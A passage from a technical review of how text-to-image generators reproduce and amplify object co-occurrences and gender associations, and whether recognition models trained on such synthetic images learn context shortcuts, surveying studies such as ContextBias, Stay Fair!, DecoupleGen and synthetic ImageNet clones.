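On the difficult prompts, FLUX.1 improved from an average grade of 2.2 to 3.1 out of 5, which still leaves many pictures wrong. Using GPT-4o both to write the substitutes and to grade the results could favor the method, but the score also rose to 59.5 when a small open model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights) wrote the substitutes. In a study with 61 participants, people chose the repaired picture as the better match 81% of the time against FLUX.1 and 70% against Stable Diffusion 3. On simple prompts without a contradiction, the repair made almost no difference (93.5 and 93.1).

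Huberman and colleagues traced 63% of the remaining failures to a poor choice of substitute. Another third came from limits of the generator, such as its difficulty producing an empty swimming pool even with suitable substitutes. The scores do not show how many errors involve a companion, because Whoops! also includes prompts about other things, such as a glove with six fingers.

### Associations that come with a single word

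In *How Bias Binds*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) studied how details added to a prompt affect the gender of people in generated pictures. Their main example is "an assistant wearing a pink hat". In the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers for the generator, "pink" is close to the average for pictures of women, while "hat" is close to the average for pictures of men. They argue that the combination pushes the picture further toward a woman than "assistant" does alone.

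The measurements for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model, are less uniform than the example. Li, Chang and Chen used a gender imbalance score, where lower is better. Adding details raised the score from 0.26 to 0.35 for assistants and from 0.59 to 0.68 for secretaries, but lowered it from 0.96 to 0.69 for mechanics and from 0.97 to 0.63 for nurses. The average was 0.69 both with and without the details. The details can therefore weaken a gender association as well as strengthen it, presumably depending on whether they are associated with the same gender as the occupation.

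Their remedy removes the gender component from the words' numerical representations. If the picture drifts toward one gender as it forms, the remedy adds some of the opposite component. On plain prompts, it cut the average imbalance from 0.69 to 0.04, while a score for how well the pictures matched the prompt fell from 0.74 to 0.68. They report an improvement of more than 10% on prompts with added details.

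The study covers only gender and occupations, but the same thing could happen when someone varies the setting to balance a training set. If the prompt asks for skis in a living room, the generator may also add a sofa, a lamp and a person on the sofa.

### People's roles in unrelated settings

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the setting removes the things that usually accompany a role. It used 18 prompts for each of 92 roles, most of them occupations. Some prompts named only the role ("a photo of a baker"), some added a related place and activity, and others added unrelated ones. FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image each made ten pictures for each of the 1,656 prompts, or 66,240 pictures in total. GPT-5-mini then described every picture under 30 headings, including clothing, objects, lighting and the person's apparent gender.

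For each heading, Kolli and colleagues calculated how concentrated the descriptions were:

concentration = 1 − *H* / log *n*

Here *n* is the number of possible labels and *H* is the entropy, which is largest when all labels are equally common. The result is 0 for an even spread and 1 if every picture has the same label. With two labels, a 90-to-10 split gives 0.53.

Kolli and colleagues' main finding is that concentration increased in unrelated settings, from 0.452 to 0.499, when the pictures of all 92 roles were pooled. When they calculated concentration for each role and then averaged, it fell slightly, from 0.724 to 0.694. They conclude that unrelated settings make different roles look more like one another. For example, if a baker, a judge and a welder all go jogging in the same kind of sunny park, the pooled pictures become more uniform, although none of the three looks more typical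 of the job.

Some associations hardly weakened in incongruous settings, though they did not generally grow stronger. Depending on the generator, aprons appeared in 31 to 33% of the pictures of bakers, and the share varied by at most 4.4 percentage points between the three kinds of prompt. Gloves appeared in 29 to 32% of the pictures of welders, and that share varied by at most 2.6 points. Between 98 and 100% of the dancers were women, again with little variation. Kolli and colleagues chose these examples from 96,310 labels to illustrate persistence, so the examples don't show how common persistence is.

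In the same study, Kolli and colleagues report more broadly that 95% of the links between a role and an object label did not change significantly when they reworded the prompt or substituted another place or activity. This is weak evidence that the links are stable, because the average object label appeared in only 0.3% of the plain pictures, and a test can hardly detect a change in something that rare.

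The audit also depends on a VLM, which may hallucinate objects. Three people checked 1,200 of the pictures, and the automatic descriptions matched theirs about 83% of the time. Hallucinated aprons are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though they could affect small differences.

A finding about roles applies only partly to ordinary objects. A baker in a park looks like any other person without an apron, flour or an oven, so the generator has to include some visible sign of the job to follow the prompt. Skis, by contrast, are recognizable without a skier. The persistence of tools and clothing may therefore overstate how often an object's usual companions appear with it in a new setting. Still, the study shows that naming a new setting does not guarantee that old companions disappear, and this probably applies to objects too. Huberman and colleagues report that "a duck" almost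 always produces water in the background and "a polar bear" produces snow, but they give no counts, and these prompts do not specify a setting.

### Traces of the training photographs

These associations presumably come from the training photographs, but the audits don't show this because they don't compare the generated images with those photographs. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, made such a comparison possible by training their own generators on three large collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A classifier trained to tell which collection a photograph came from was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

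Zeng and colleagues then trained a separate diffusion model on each of the three collections and generated images without prompts. A classifier trained on these images identified the source collection 77.6% of the time, so most of what distinguishes the collections apparently survives in the generated images. But the classifier may also have relied on small flaws particular to each generator, since the three were trained separately. Comparing two generators trained on different samples of the same collection would show how much these flaws matter.

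Another of their experiments avoids this problem by using one generator for all the pictures. A VLM wrote a short caption for each photograph, and SDXL-Turbo, an existing text-to-image model, made a new picture from the caption. The classifier still identified the original collection 58.1% of the time. Only the caption's description of the photograph's content carried over to the new picture, so the collections must differ in what they show and not only in compression or image quality.

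Neither result is specifically about co-occurrence. The collections also differ in brightness, and the average color of a real photograph was enough to identify its collection 48.5% of the time. In the caption experiment, the differences could come from which objects appear at all rather than which appear together. The results make it likely that a generator trained on images of skis with skiers will keep pairing them, but it would take a training experiment to find out whether that harms a recognition model.

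### How guidance exaggerates a co-occurrence

A generator that only copied its training frequencies would show skis alone as rarely as the training photographs do. Guidance can make such pictures even rarer. In its original form, guidance works on a principle similar to the one behind the dumbbell pictures. A classifier estimates at every step how well the unfinished picture matches the prompt, and the program shifts the picture in the direction that raises the estimate. Most current generators don't use a separate classifier, but predict the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference.

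Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, write the distribution that guidance aims for as

*p*<sub>w</sub>(picture given prompt) ∝ *p*(picture) × *p*(prompt given picture)<sup>w</sup>

The first factor is how probable a picture is without a prompt, and the second is how well the prompt fits it. When the exponent *w* is 1, this is Bayes' rule without guidance. A larger exponent favors pictures that fit the prompt especially well, including those with a companion object typical of the prompt.

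The effect on a companion is easy to calculate if one assumes that the fit depends only on whether the companion is there. Write its frequency as odds, both for all images and for images that match the prompt. Then

guided odds = odds in all images × (odds for the prompt / odds in all images)<sup>w</sup>

Suppose people appear in half of all images (odds of 1) and in 90% of ski images (odds of 9). With an exponent of 2, the odds for ski images become 1 × 9² = 81, so people appear in 98.8% of the generated ones. Among 10,000 generated ski images, the number without a person falls from 1,000 to about 120. If people appeared in 2,180 of 2,209 ski images, as in COCO-Stuff, and still in half of all images, about one generated ski image in 5,650 would have no person in it.

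Guidance doesn't always favor the majority, as other invented frequencies show.

| Companion in all images | Companion for the prompt | Exponent 2 | Exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 20% | 54% | 85% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 67% |

In the second row, a companion that most matching pictures lack appears in more than half of the generated ones, because it is four times as common with this prompt as in general. In the last row, a very common companion becomes less common because it is slightly rarer with this prompt than elsewhere. The direction of the change depends on whether the companion is a sign of the prompt, which is the same idea as specificity in the kitchen example with the toaster.

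### Measurements of guided generators

Real samplers only approximate this calculation, because the formula gives a separate target for every noise level, and following these targets step by step does not generally lead to exactly the last one. The assumption about fit is also too simple, since a sharp close-up of skis without a person may match the prompt very well. *Stay Fair!* gives the default settings of common generators as 4.0 for FLUX.2 and 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. At these settings, the simple formula would eliminate almost every exception.

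The cleanest test in *Stay Fair!* uses handwritten digits colored red or green. In the training set, the share of red ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another, and was 50% overall. Without guidance, the generated shares differed from these by about 2 percentage points. With guidance, the digits' shares moved further apart, and about two thirds of the movement came between the two lowest guidance settings. The simple formula predicts the largest changes there, because a share close to 100% has little room to grow. In another test, the same generator shifted toward opposite colors when the guiding classifier had learned opposite associations, so guidance must determine the direction of the shift.

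The study also generated faces for 33 occupations with FLUX.2. At the most unequal setting, the average occupation was about 94% one gender, less than the near-total uniformity the simple formula predicts. Increasing guidance tended to lower the share of women in occupations where that share started below about 63%, even if women were the majority. This fits the formula if pictures made without a prompt contain more women than men. Shifting the empty prompt toward men moved the dividing line to 50%, as expected. The largest racial group's share sometimes fell as guidance increased, for example in pictures of singers.

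Digits on colored backgrounds come closer to objects in a context. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained generators on digits that had a typical background color in 90% or 99% of the training images. Stronger guidance increased the share of typical backgrounds. It was above the training share at high settings, and below it when guidance was weak and the process had few steps. (Their scale starts at 0 for no guidance, so their 1 corresponds to an exponent of 2.)

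The number of steps affects the output of large generators too, although the formula doesn't contain it. When Roos and colleagues varied the number of steps for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps. They suspect that the small numerical errors from using fewer steps push some pictures off the usual path. Picture quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising, so using fewer steps might preserve some variety with little loss of quality.

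Roos and colleagues also warn against calling every unequal result an amplification. They cite Seshadri and colleagues, who compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with its training photographs and found that much of the apparent increase in gender bias came from a mismatch between detailed training captions and short test prompts. The same could happen with skis. If captions for photographs with a skier usually mention the skier, the photographs captioned only "skis" may contain fewer people than ski photographs in general, and pictures generated from the prompt "skis" should be compared with those. Neither study of guidance counted how often something commonly seen with an object, such as a person with skis, appeared in the pictures, so the rise from 90% to 98.8% has been calculated but not measured. To test it, someone would have to generate pictures from the same prompt at several guidance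 settings, count the people, and compare the counts with those from photographs that have similar captions.

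## Experiments that train recognition models on generated images

When a generator adds a skier that the prompt didn't request, the addition matters for recognition only if a model trained on such pictures learns to rely on the skier. The cleanest test would be to train one network on generated pictures that include the objects that usually appear with the subject, train another on generated pictures without them, and compare the two on photographs. Most researchers have instead trained a network on whatever the generator produced and compared it with one trained on photographs. That comparison can't separate the effect of context from the effects of other differences between generated pictures and photographs.

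### How much synthetic clones depend on context

*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) compared four synthetic clones with nine networks trained on photographs. (This is a different Singh from the one who led the study of skis and people.) Two of the clones learned to predict the class named in each prompt. A third, SynCLR, learned features without labels, but it is only partly synthetic because its last layer was trained on ImageNet photographs. The fourth, SynCLIP, learned to match pictures with captions, as CLIP does.

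They measured dependence on context in two ways. One uses FOCUS, a collection of about 21,000 photographs with labels for the object, location, weather and time of day. Some of these attributes are uncommon for the object, such as a forest for an airplane. The score is a ratio:

context ratio = accuracy with *k* uncommon attributes / accuracy with none

The paper calls this ratio "context bias", although a higher value means less dependence on context. The other measure is the background gap from the pasting experiment by Xiao and colleagues, which is the difference in accuracy between fitting and random backgrounds. A smaller gap is better.

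| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Context ratio (one / two uncommon attributes) | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million photographs | 80.1% | 61.3% / 38.7% | 5.7 points |
| ResNet-50 clone | 1.2 million generated | 42.9% | 62.3% / 44.5% | 8.5 points |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million photographs | 76.8% | 67.2% / 49.7% | 7.9 points |
| ViT-B clone | 16 million generated | 51.0% | 66.1% / 50.3% | 5.4 points |
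| MoCo v3 (no labels) | 1.2 million photographs | 76.7% | 62.3% / 45.0% | 9.5 points |
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 142 million photographs | 84.5% | 69.1% / 54.5% | 6.0 points |
| SynCLR (no labels) | 600 million generated | 80.5% | 70.0% / 58.4% | 6.2 points |
| CLIP | 400 million photographs | 68.3% | 76.8% / 63.1% | 5.9 points |
| SynCLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1% | 71.5% / 54.4% | 5.3 points |

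The clones, which are trained on generated images, are mostly no more dependent on context than comparable networks trained on photographs. SynCLR has the best context ratios of the networks trained without labels, while SynCLIP does clearly worse than CLIP. A network's design often matters more than whether its training images are photographs or generated. Among networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs, the ratio for two uncommon attributes ranges from 38.7% for ResNet-50 to 55.6% for ConvNeXt, a newer design.

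Three of the clones have much lower overall accuracy than their counterparts, which makes both measures harder to interpret. Falls from 80% to 40% and from 40% to 20% give the same ratio. A weak network may also recognize only the clearest objects, for which context matters least, and this would raise its ratio. But bad weather and darkness make objects harder to see, and clones do badly on poor images. When Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues added artificial snow to ImageNet photographs, the ResNet-50 clone scored 7.1% and the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 44.3%. A low ratio can therefore reflect poor visibility as well as an unusual setting.

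The background gap is a difference in percentage points, so it can make a weak network look less dependent on the background than it is. The ResNet-50 clone scores only 44.4% when the background fits, so a drop of 8.5 points is a loss of 19% of its correct answers. The ordinary ResNet-50 loses less than 7%. The other three clones lose 7 to 7.5%, which is within the range of the photograph-trained networks in the table (6.5 to 11.3%). Only the ResNet-50 clone falls outside this range, although its context ratio is better than that of the ordinary ResNet-50.

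### Pairing classes with random places

The random places in the prompts may explain the good results. For the ResNet-50 clone, each prompt combined a class name and its broader category with a place chosen at random from a list of 365. For SynCLIP, a language model wrote each caption from an object and a random place. If the places are independent of the classes, as with ObjectNet's random rooms, the context factor in Bayes' rule is 1.

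Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data*, worked out this idea before diffusion models were in common use. They drew objects and backgrounds independently and trained networks to recognize traffic signs and handwritten characters from one synthetic example per class. They call a classifier context-agnostic if changing the background never changes its distribution of answers. They also point out that showing every object and every background once takes relatively few pictures, but showing every combination takes as many pictures as the number of objects times the number of backgrounds, and a small random sample will contain accidental pairings that a network can learn. With 1,000 classes and 365 places there are 365,000 combinations, so the ResNet-50 clone's 1.2 million pictures allow about three for each.

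Jin and Rinard often used the previous training picture as the background for the next object, which had a different label, to avoid accidental pairings of objects and backgrounds. The network had just learned to associate that picture with one label and now had to give another. This works because their program controlled exactly what went into each picture. A text prompt gives much less control, and Huberman and colleagues found that generators often fail on combinations that contradict their training.

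As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the places on the list are snowy. When prompted for skis, a generator draws the requested place 80% of the time and snow otherwise. For other objects, it always draws the requested place. Snow then appears in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24% of the ski pictures and 5% of the others, a context factor of 4.8. If 95% of ski photographs and 5% of other photographs showed snow, the factor would be 19. Random places would therefore weaken the shortcut in this case without removing it. They also don't directly change which companions appear with an object, since a skier can appear in a kitchen too.

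The results for the clones only partly fit this explanation. The ResNet-50 clone has a better context ratio than its counterpart but a worse background gap. SynCLIP, which also used random places, has a worse context ratio than CLIP. The ViT-B clone used only class names, yet it still did about as well as the ordinary ViT-B on the context ratio and better on the background gap.

Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues made a more informative comparison, using different prompts for the same network, the ViT-B clone with 16 million pictures. The ratio for two uncommon attributes was 0.50 with plain class names, 0.50 with 80 standard templates such as "high-quality photo of", and 0.59 with a descriptive caption added to the class name. Overall accuracy also rose from 51% with class names to 60% with captions. But the captions did not pair classes with random settings. The example caption for a tench,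 a kind of fish, is "a man holding a fish", which names a likely companion. More varied pictures may therefore reduce dependence on context even if some of the usual pairings remain.

Training on more pictures of the same kind did not reliably help. For SynCLIP, the ratio fell from 0.58 with 64 million generated pictures to 0.54 with 371 million. Over the same range, it rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with photographs and stayed at 0.61 with a mixture of both.

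The later paper *Beyond Objects* (2025) combines random settings with more realistic pictures. A captioning model describes the background and pose in each training photograph. The researchers fine-tune a generator on these descriptions and the class names, then generate new pictures with background and pose drawn at random from the whole collection. These backgrounds and poses occur in real photographs, whereas some combinations of a class and a place from a list do not.

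### Ambiguous names and too little variety

Context does not explain why most clones are so much less accurate than networks trained on photographs. Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) looked for other reasons in *Diversity and Diffusion*. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 1,200 training pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the official class descriptions as prompts. A network trained on these pictures scored 23.0% on ImageNet photographs, while the same network trained on photographs scored 80.8%.

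Some of the pictures showed the wrong meaning of the class name. For "drake", ImageNet has male ducks, but the generator drew the musician Drake. Marwood and colleagues generated 50 pictures per class and used a classifier trained on photographs to label them. They then reviewed the 300 classes with the lowest accuracy and clarified 105 prompts. This raised the score on photographs only from 23.0% to 26.3%, so ambiguous names explain a small part of the gap.

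Lowering guidance helped much more. With the clarified prompts, reducing guidance from the default of 7.5 to 2.5 raised accuracy from 26.3% to 43.4%. At 1.0, the pictures were mostly incoherent and the results were much worse. Marwood and colleagues also kept guidance at 2.5 and gave every picture its own prompt by adding random words for size, position, appearance and photographic style, which raised accuracy to 45.3%.

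One measure of variety is how far the pictures of a class lie from their average in CLIP's numerical representation. Pictures generated with default guidance scored 1.23, those with low guidance 2.05, those with varied prompts 2.49 and ImageNet photographs 2.98. The accuracy of networks trained on each set, when tested on photographs, rose in the same order. A network trained and tested on pictures with default guidance was 98.8% accurate, which also suggests that the test pictures closely resembled the training pictures.

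This fits the earlier calculation of how guidance makes exceptions rarer, but Marwood and colleagues didn't count companions or settings. Lower guidance also made the pictures less saturated and less like professional photographs, which Marwood and colleagues think brought them closer to ImageNet. The 17-point gain therefore can't be attributed to more varied contexts alone.

### Newer generators and worse training data

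Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, found that better generators widened this gap when the prompts were simple. They compared thirteen openly available generators released from 2022 to 2025. Each generator made 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes from the class name alone, with guidance at 2.0. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set of 100,000 pictures and tested it on photographs and on new pictures from the same generator. The table shows some of the results.

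| Source of training pictures | Release | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on its own kind of picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | | 73.0% | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | October 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | February 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | August 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | January 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
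| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline is uneven, but the oldest generator produced the best training set and Qwen-Image the worst. Generators that followed prompts more accurately in standard tests tended to produce worse training sets. The last column shows that the networks had learned to tell the generated pictures apart very well, so poor training can't explain their low scores on photographs.

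Adamkiewicz and colleagues propose several causes. To test texture, they trained a network that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. To test overall shape, they trained another on depth maps, which record the distance to each part of the scene and contain no texture. The gap between generated pictures and photographs was much wider for texture than for shape. It was also wider when they kept only fine detail than when they kept only coarse structure. Part of the damage to fine detail occurs when a generator compresses and reconstructs an image. But when they trained on ImageNet photographs put through the same process, accuracy fell only from 73.0% to about 70%.

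They also found that the generated pictures were less varied. They measured coverage, the share of photographs with at least one generated picture among their close neighbors in CLIP's representation, and density, which counts how many generated pictures fall near photographs. Many of the generators that made poor training sets had high density and low coverage because their pictures clustered around a few typical examples.

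Longer prompts reduced the problem. GPT-4.1-nano described the foreground, background and visible objects of each training photograph in two or three sentences, and the generators used these descriptions together with the class name. Coverage and accuracy rose, especially for generators that had done badly with class names alone, though texture hardly improved. Adamkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that this is a best case, because people who need synthetic pictures usually don't have photographs to describe.

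None of these experiments isolates context, because the descriptions changed the pose, the viewpoint and the other objects as well as the background. Adamkiewicz and colleagues observe that newer generators often put the object in the center of the picture, in front of a plain or blurred background. A network trained on these pictures has little context to rely on, but it also gets no practice in finding an object among other things. It could therefore be inaccurate without depending much on context.

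The study therefore does not contradict the 2024 benchmark, which mainly measures how much of its original accuracy a network keeps in an unusual setting, however high or low that accuracy was. Both studies, like Marwood and colleagues, found that classifiers trained only on Stable Diffusion pictures were much less accurate overall. SynCLR came close to networks trained on photographs, but it learned from 600 million pictures and its last layer was trained on photographs. The clones in the benchmark came from older generators, so it is still unknown whether clones of FLUX or Qwen-Image depend more on context. The background test by Xiao and colleagues would be an easy way to find out.

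### Rare combinations made from real photographs

Liang and colleagues dealt with context more directly by generating the combinations that the training photographs lack. Their method, DecoupleGen, adapts a generator to one photograph at a time so that the new pictures look like the rest of the dataset.

They first tried it on NICO, a collection of pictures showing 60 kinds of object in six kinds of context, with one kind of object per picture. They generated 229,000 pictures, enough to make all combinations of object and context equally common in the combined training set.

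| Training set | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NICO photographs only | 85.3% | 35.0% |
| With 229,000 plainly prompted pictures | 85.2% | 33.5% |
| With 229,000 pictures from Feedback Guidance | 85.3% | 49.2% |
| With 229,000 pictures from DecoupleGen | 85.8% | 49.2% |

The pictures generated from plain prompts nominally balanced the dataset but did not improve worst-group accuracy. The drop of 1.5 points is well within the uncertainty of the first figure, about 4 points. Feedback Guidance, an earlier method, uses the same prompts but steers the generator toward pictures for which an ordinary classifier's predictions are uncertain. It matched DecoupleGen on the worst group, so adapting the generator to individual photographs wasn't necessary for this gain.

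Worst-group accuracy can also depend on a few test pictures. When Liang and colleagues left out combinations with fewer than 25 validation pictures, all the generation methods, including plain prompts, performed similarly and improved on the ordinary classifier. The gap between 33.5% and 49.2% therefore exaggerates how much the methods differ.

Photographs in COCO-Stuff usually contain several objects, and changing one often requires changing the others. DecoupleGen handles a photograph of, say, a person with a handbag as follows:

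1. Masks divide the photograph into the handbag, the person and everything else.
2. The program fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2 on this photograph and teaches it a new "word" for each of the three regions.
3. It then asks for "a photo of handbag at" the learned background, which leaves out the person. Other prompts replace the person with something similar, such as a dog.
4. A segmentation model labels the result, and the program keeps it only if it shows a handbag and no person.
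5. The remaining pictures join the original photographs as training data for a ResNet-50.

The fine-tuning in step 2 reduces the sum of two losses. For a region with mask *M*, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, they are

reconstruction loss = ‖*M* × (added noise − predicted noise)‖²

attention loss = ‖attention to the new word − *M*‖²

The reconstruction loss makes the new word reproduce its region, and the attention loss keeps the word from affecting the rest of the picture. The generator draws a new handbag from the ordinary word "handbag" instead of pasting the original back in, so it can put the bag on a chair rather than leave it hanging in the air where the person held it.

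### Results on COCO

The table gives mAP for the twenty objects most dependent on a companion. The methods that added 18,000 pictures all used the same number per object and the same check for the companion.

| Change to training | Without the companion | With the companion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.10 | 64.80 |
| Tenfold weight on exclusive photographs | 28.21 | 59.89 |
| 18,000 plainly prompted pictures | 23.90 | 64.87 |
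| 18,000 inpainted pictures | 25.34 | 64.77 |
| 18,000 pictures from Feedback Guidance | 25.55 | 65.01 |
| 18,000 pictures from DecoupleGen | 27.20 | 65.56 |
| 96,000 pictures from DecoupleGen | 29.52 | 66.43 |

Here DecoupleGen did better than the other generators. Pictures generated from plain prompts again made no difference, even though the check had removed those that showed the companion, so correct labels and unusual combinations were apparently not enough to help. Liang and colleagues found that such pictures show the object more prominently and in simpler scenes than COCO photographs, and that they lie farther from the photographs in a map of the features that a network extracts.

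Giving existing photographs a tenfold weight achieved most of the gain on exclusive images without any generated pictures. It scored 28.21, which is 1.3 points below the best result. However, the weighting again worsened recognition with the companion, while DecoupleGen improved it. On PASCAL, a smaller collection, DecoupleGen lost this advantage. It scored 64.26 on exclusive images, compared with 63.00 for the weighting, but 85.08 with the companion, compared with 86.23.

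On COCO, the difference between the two kinds of image fell only from 40.7 to 36.9 points, and not all of the improvement concerns context. The average for 60 other objects, which the method did not target, rose from 72.54 to 73.52, with gains of more than 3 points for chairs and ovens. The additional training pictures probably helped in general, and their labels, which came from a segmentation model, may have transferred some of that model's ability to recognize objects.

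### Higher accuracy with the same bias score

Liang and colleagues also calculated bias scores for 14 objects with enough test pictures, not including skis. The score improved for only three of them, although average precision without the companion improved for 13. Both results are possible because the bias score is a ratio. Suppose a classifier gives an object an average probability of 0.60 with its companion and 0.30 without it. If training raises these to 0.70 and 0.35, the classifier is better at finding the object in both cases, but the bias score is still 2.

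The microwave's average precision, for example, rose from about 31 to 38 in images without a cabinet and from about 59 to 68 in images with one. Its bias score got slightly worse, rising from 1.49 to 1.60.

The bias score can also improve while accuracy falls. The split-feature method from the original COCO study improved the score for eight of the 14 objects. For cups, the score improved from 1.90 to 1.62, but average precision without a table fell from about 30 to 25. Liang and colleagues therefore consider accuracy more informative, and it is more informative for someone who needs to find microwaves. But DecoupleGen left the bias scores nearly unchanged, which means it mostly made the classifier better at recognizing objects, with or without their companions, and did little to reduce its relative dependence on the companions.

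### New companions in the generated pictures

Removing one object that often appears with a target object can strengthen the target's association with another. Many photographs of a person with a wine glass also show a dining table. DecoupleGen removed the person and kept the table, so the generated set paired wine glasses with tables more often than the original photographs did. The generator also sometimes put a spoon next to the cup when asked for a cup without a dining table, although neither the original photograph nor the prompt included a spoon.

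The check for the old pairing finds no problem in these images, so only a check across the whole dataset would find the new one. Liang and colleagues suggest tracking which objects appear together as the images are generated, and generating more to correct any imbalance.

They found no clear sign that the new pairings harmed the classifier. For each object, they also calculated the bias score for its second-strongest companion, which the method had not targeted. The score improved for 9 of 13 objects and stayed about the same for the others. But an object's second-strongest companion in the photographs may not be the one it was newly paired with in the generated images. The test also provides little evidence about false reports, such as when the classifier predicts a spoon because the image contains a cup.

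The method needs separate fine-tuning for every photograph, which takes a long time on a large dataset. It also fails on very small objects, such as a remote control that covered too few pixels for the generator to learn what it looked like. In crowded scenes, other objects, such as a cake, sometimes disappeared along with the person.

### Building scenes from separate parts

A program can also combine objects with unusual backgrounds directly, instead of prompting a generator for the combination. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, train a network to separate objects from backgrounds, inpaint the holes left in the backgrounds, and combine the objects with other backgrounds. They report better results than earlier methods on several tasks, even when the training set contained no exceptions to the usual pairing of object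 and background. Reweighting can't help in that case because it works by giving exceptions more weight.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a similar approach that keeps the photographed object and generates only the background. In the Waterbirds test set, water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. An inpainting model makes four new versions of each picture, two with water in the background and two with land, so the new backgrounds are unrelated to the type of bird.

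Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Object Compositions for Scalable and Accurate Learning*, generated the objects as well. They used FLUX.1-dev to generate single objects on a white background and another program to cut them out, producing 20 million cut-outs. To make a scene, their program picked 5 to 20 cut-outs and gave each a position and a distance from the camera, regardless of its category. It calculated each object's size in the picture from its real size and its distance, so a cup could be near or far but never as large as a car at the same distance. A diffusion model then added a background and matching light, and the program blended the original cut-outs back in to preserve small details.

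Training on 50,000 of these scenes raised a detector's average precision on LVIS, a test with many rare categories, from 20.1 to 29.8. For the rare categories it rose from 10.1 to 23.5. Adding 20 million web images with automatic labels gave a smaller overall gain, to 27.1.

One of their comparisons comes close to a test of context. They trained a network from scratch on 10,000 composed scenes with different layouts and tested it on COCO photographs. Average precision was 8.60 when the layout followed COCO, 9.07 when positions in the picture were random, and 10.03 with the three-dimensional arrangement. Copying the usual layout of real photographs therefore worked worst. But the gains from realistic light and edges were larger. The score was 6.28 without the step that adds a background and light, and 12.79 with that step and the blending.

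Huang, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model recognizes that a description matches nothing in the picture. Accuracy on such descriptions rose from 89.3% to as much as 97.7% after training on composed scenes, while adding two other large datasets left it at 89.3%. The increase suggests that composed scenes reduce false reports of absent objects, but the test does not distinguish absent objects that would fit the scene from those that would not.

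They also did not test objects with and without the things that usually appear alongside them. Their program picks the objects for each scene without regard to which ones usually appear together, which should weaken the links between those objects. But the diffusion model generates a background to suit the objects, and it could put snow around the skis again. The scenes also leave out interactions, so they can contain a person and skis but not a person skiing.

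### Generated pictures or retrieved photographs

The composed scenes had an advantage over the 20 million web images they were compared with, because only the scenes drew on the categories in the test. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, object that comparisons of this kind confuse the benefit of choosing pictures for the task with the benefit of generating them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 learned from LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, so one can search that collection for suitable photographs instead of generating pictures. In terms of information theory, the generated pictures can't contain more information about LAION-2B than the collection itself does.

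Geng and colleagues found photographs by searching for captions that contained the class name, or for images and captions that CLIP scored as similar to it. They generated pictures from varied captions that a language model wrote for each class. They kept the 30% of each set that best matched the class according to CLIP, then used equal numbers from each set to continue training a CLIP model.

The largest difference was on a test of recognizing aircraft types. The original model scored 64.9%, compared with 68.7% after training on 139,000 generated pictures and 82.7% after training on 139,000 retrieved photographs. Across five tests, training on photographs always worked at least as well as training on generated pictures, which sometimes made the model worse. Generating more pictures than there were photographs to retrieve did not close the gap. Geng and colleagues attribute the gap partly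 to blurring and similar flaws, and partly to wrong details, which matter a lot when two aircraft differ only in their windows or engines.

This comparison is fair for recognition in general but not for context errors. Searching for "skis" and generating them would both mostly produce pictures of skis with skiers, and Geng and colleagues did not test unusual settings. For DecoupleGen, the corresponding comparison would be to search LAION-2B for skis without people, apply the same segmentation check to the photographs and the generated pictures, train one classifier on COCO plus the photographs and another on COCO plus an equal number of generated pictures, and score both on the same exclusive images. Liang and colleagues compared their pictures only with other generated pictures and with different ways of training on COCO alone.

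Retrieval can work only if suitable photographs exist. If 1% of a million ski photographs showed no person (again an invented figure), a search could find 10,000 of them, but it might find hardly any photographs of microwaves in gardens. Geng and colleagues suggest that generated pictures may be most valuable for combinations missing from the generator's own training set. Generators are also most likely to get those combinations wrong, so someone would need to check every such picture before training on it.

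## Studies of human review before training

Reviewing generated pictures one at a time removes many faults, but it cannot prevent a model from learning to use context as a shortcut, because a reviewer rightly accepts every correct picture of skis with a skier.

An image-level check compares one picture with its label and prompt, while a dataset-level check counts how often things appear together across the whole set.

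| Problem | What the reviewer needs | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A skateboard floats in the air | The picture | Image-level |
| A picture labeled "skis" contains no skis | The picture and its label | Image-level |
| A skier appears although the prompt asked for skis alone | The picture and its prompt | Image-level |
| 98% of the ski pictures contain a skier | Counts for the whole set | Dataset-level |

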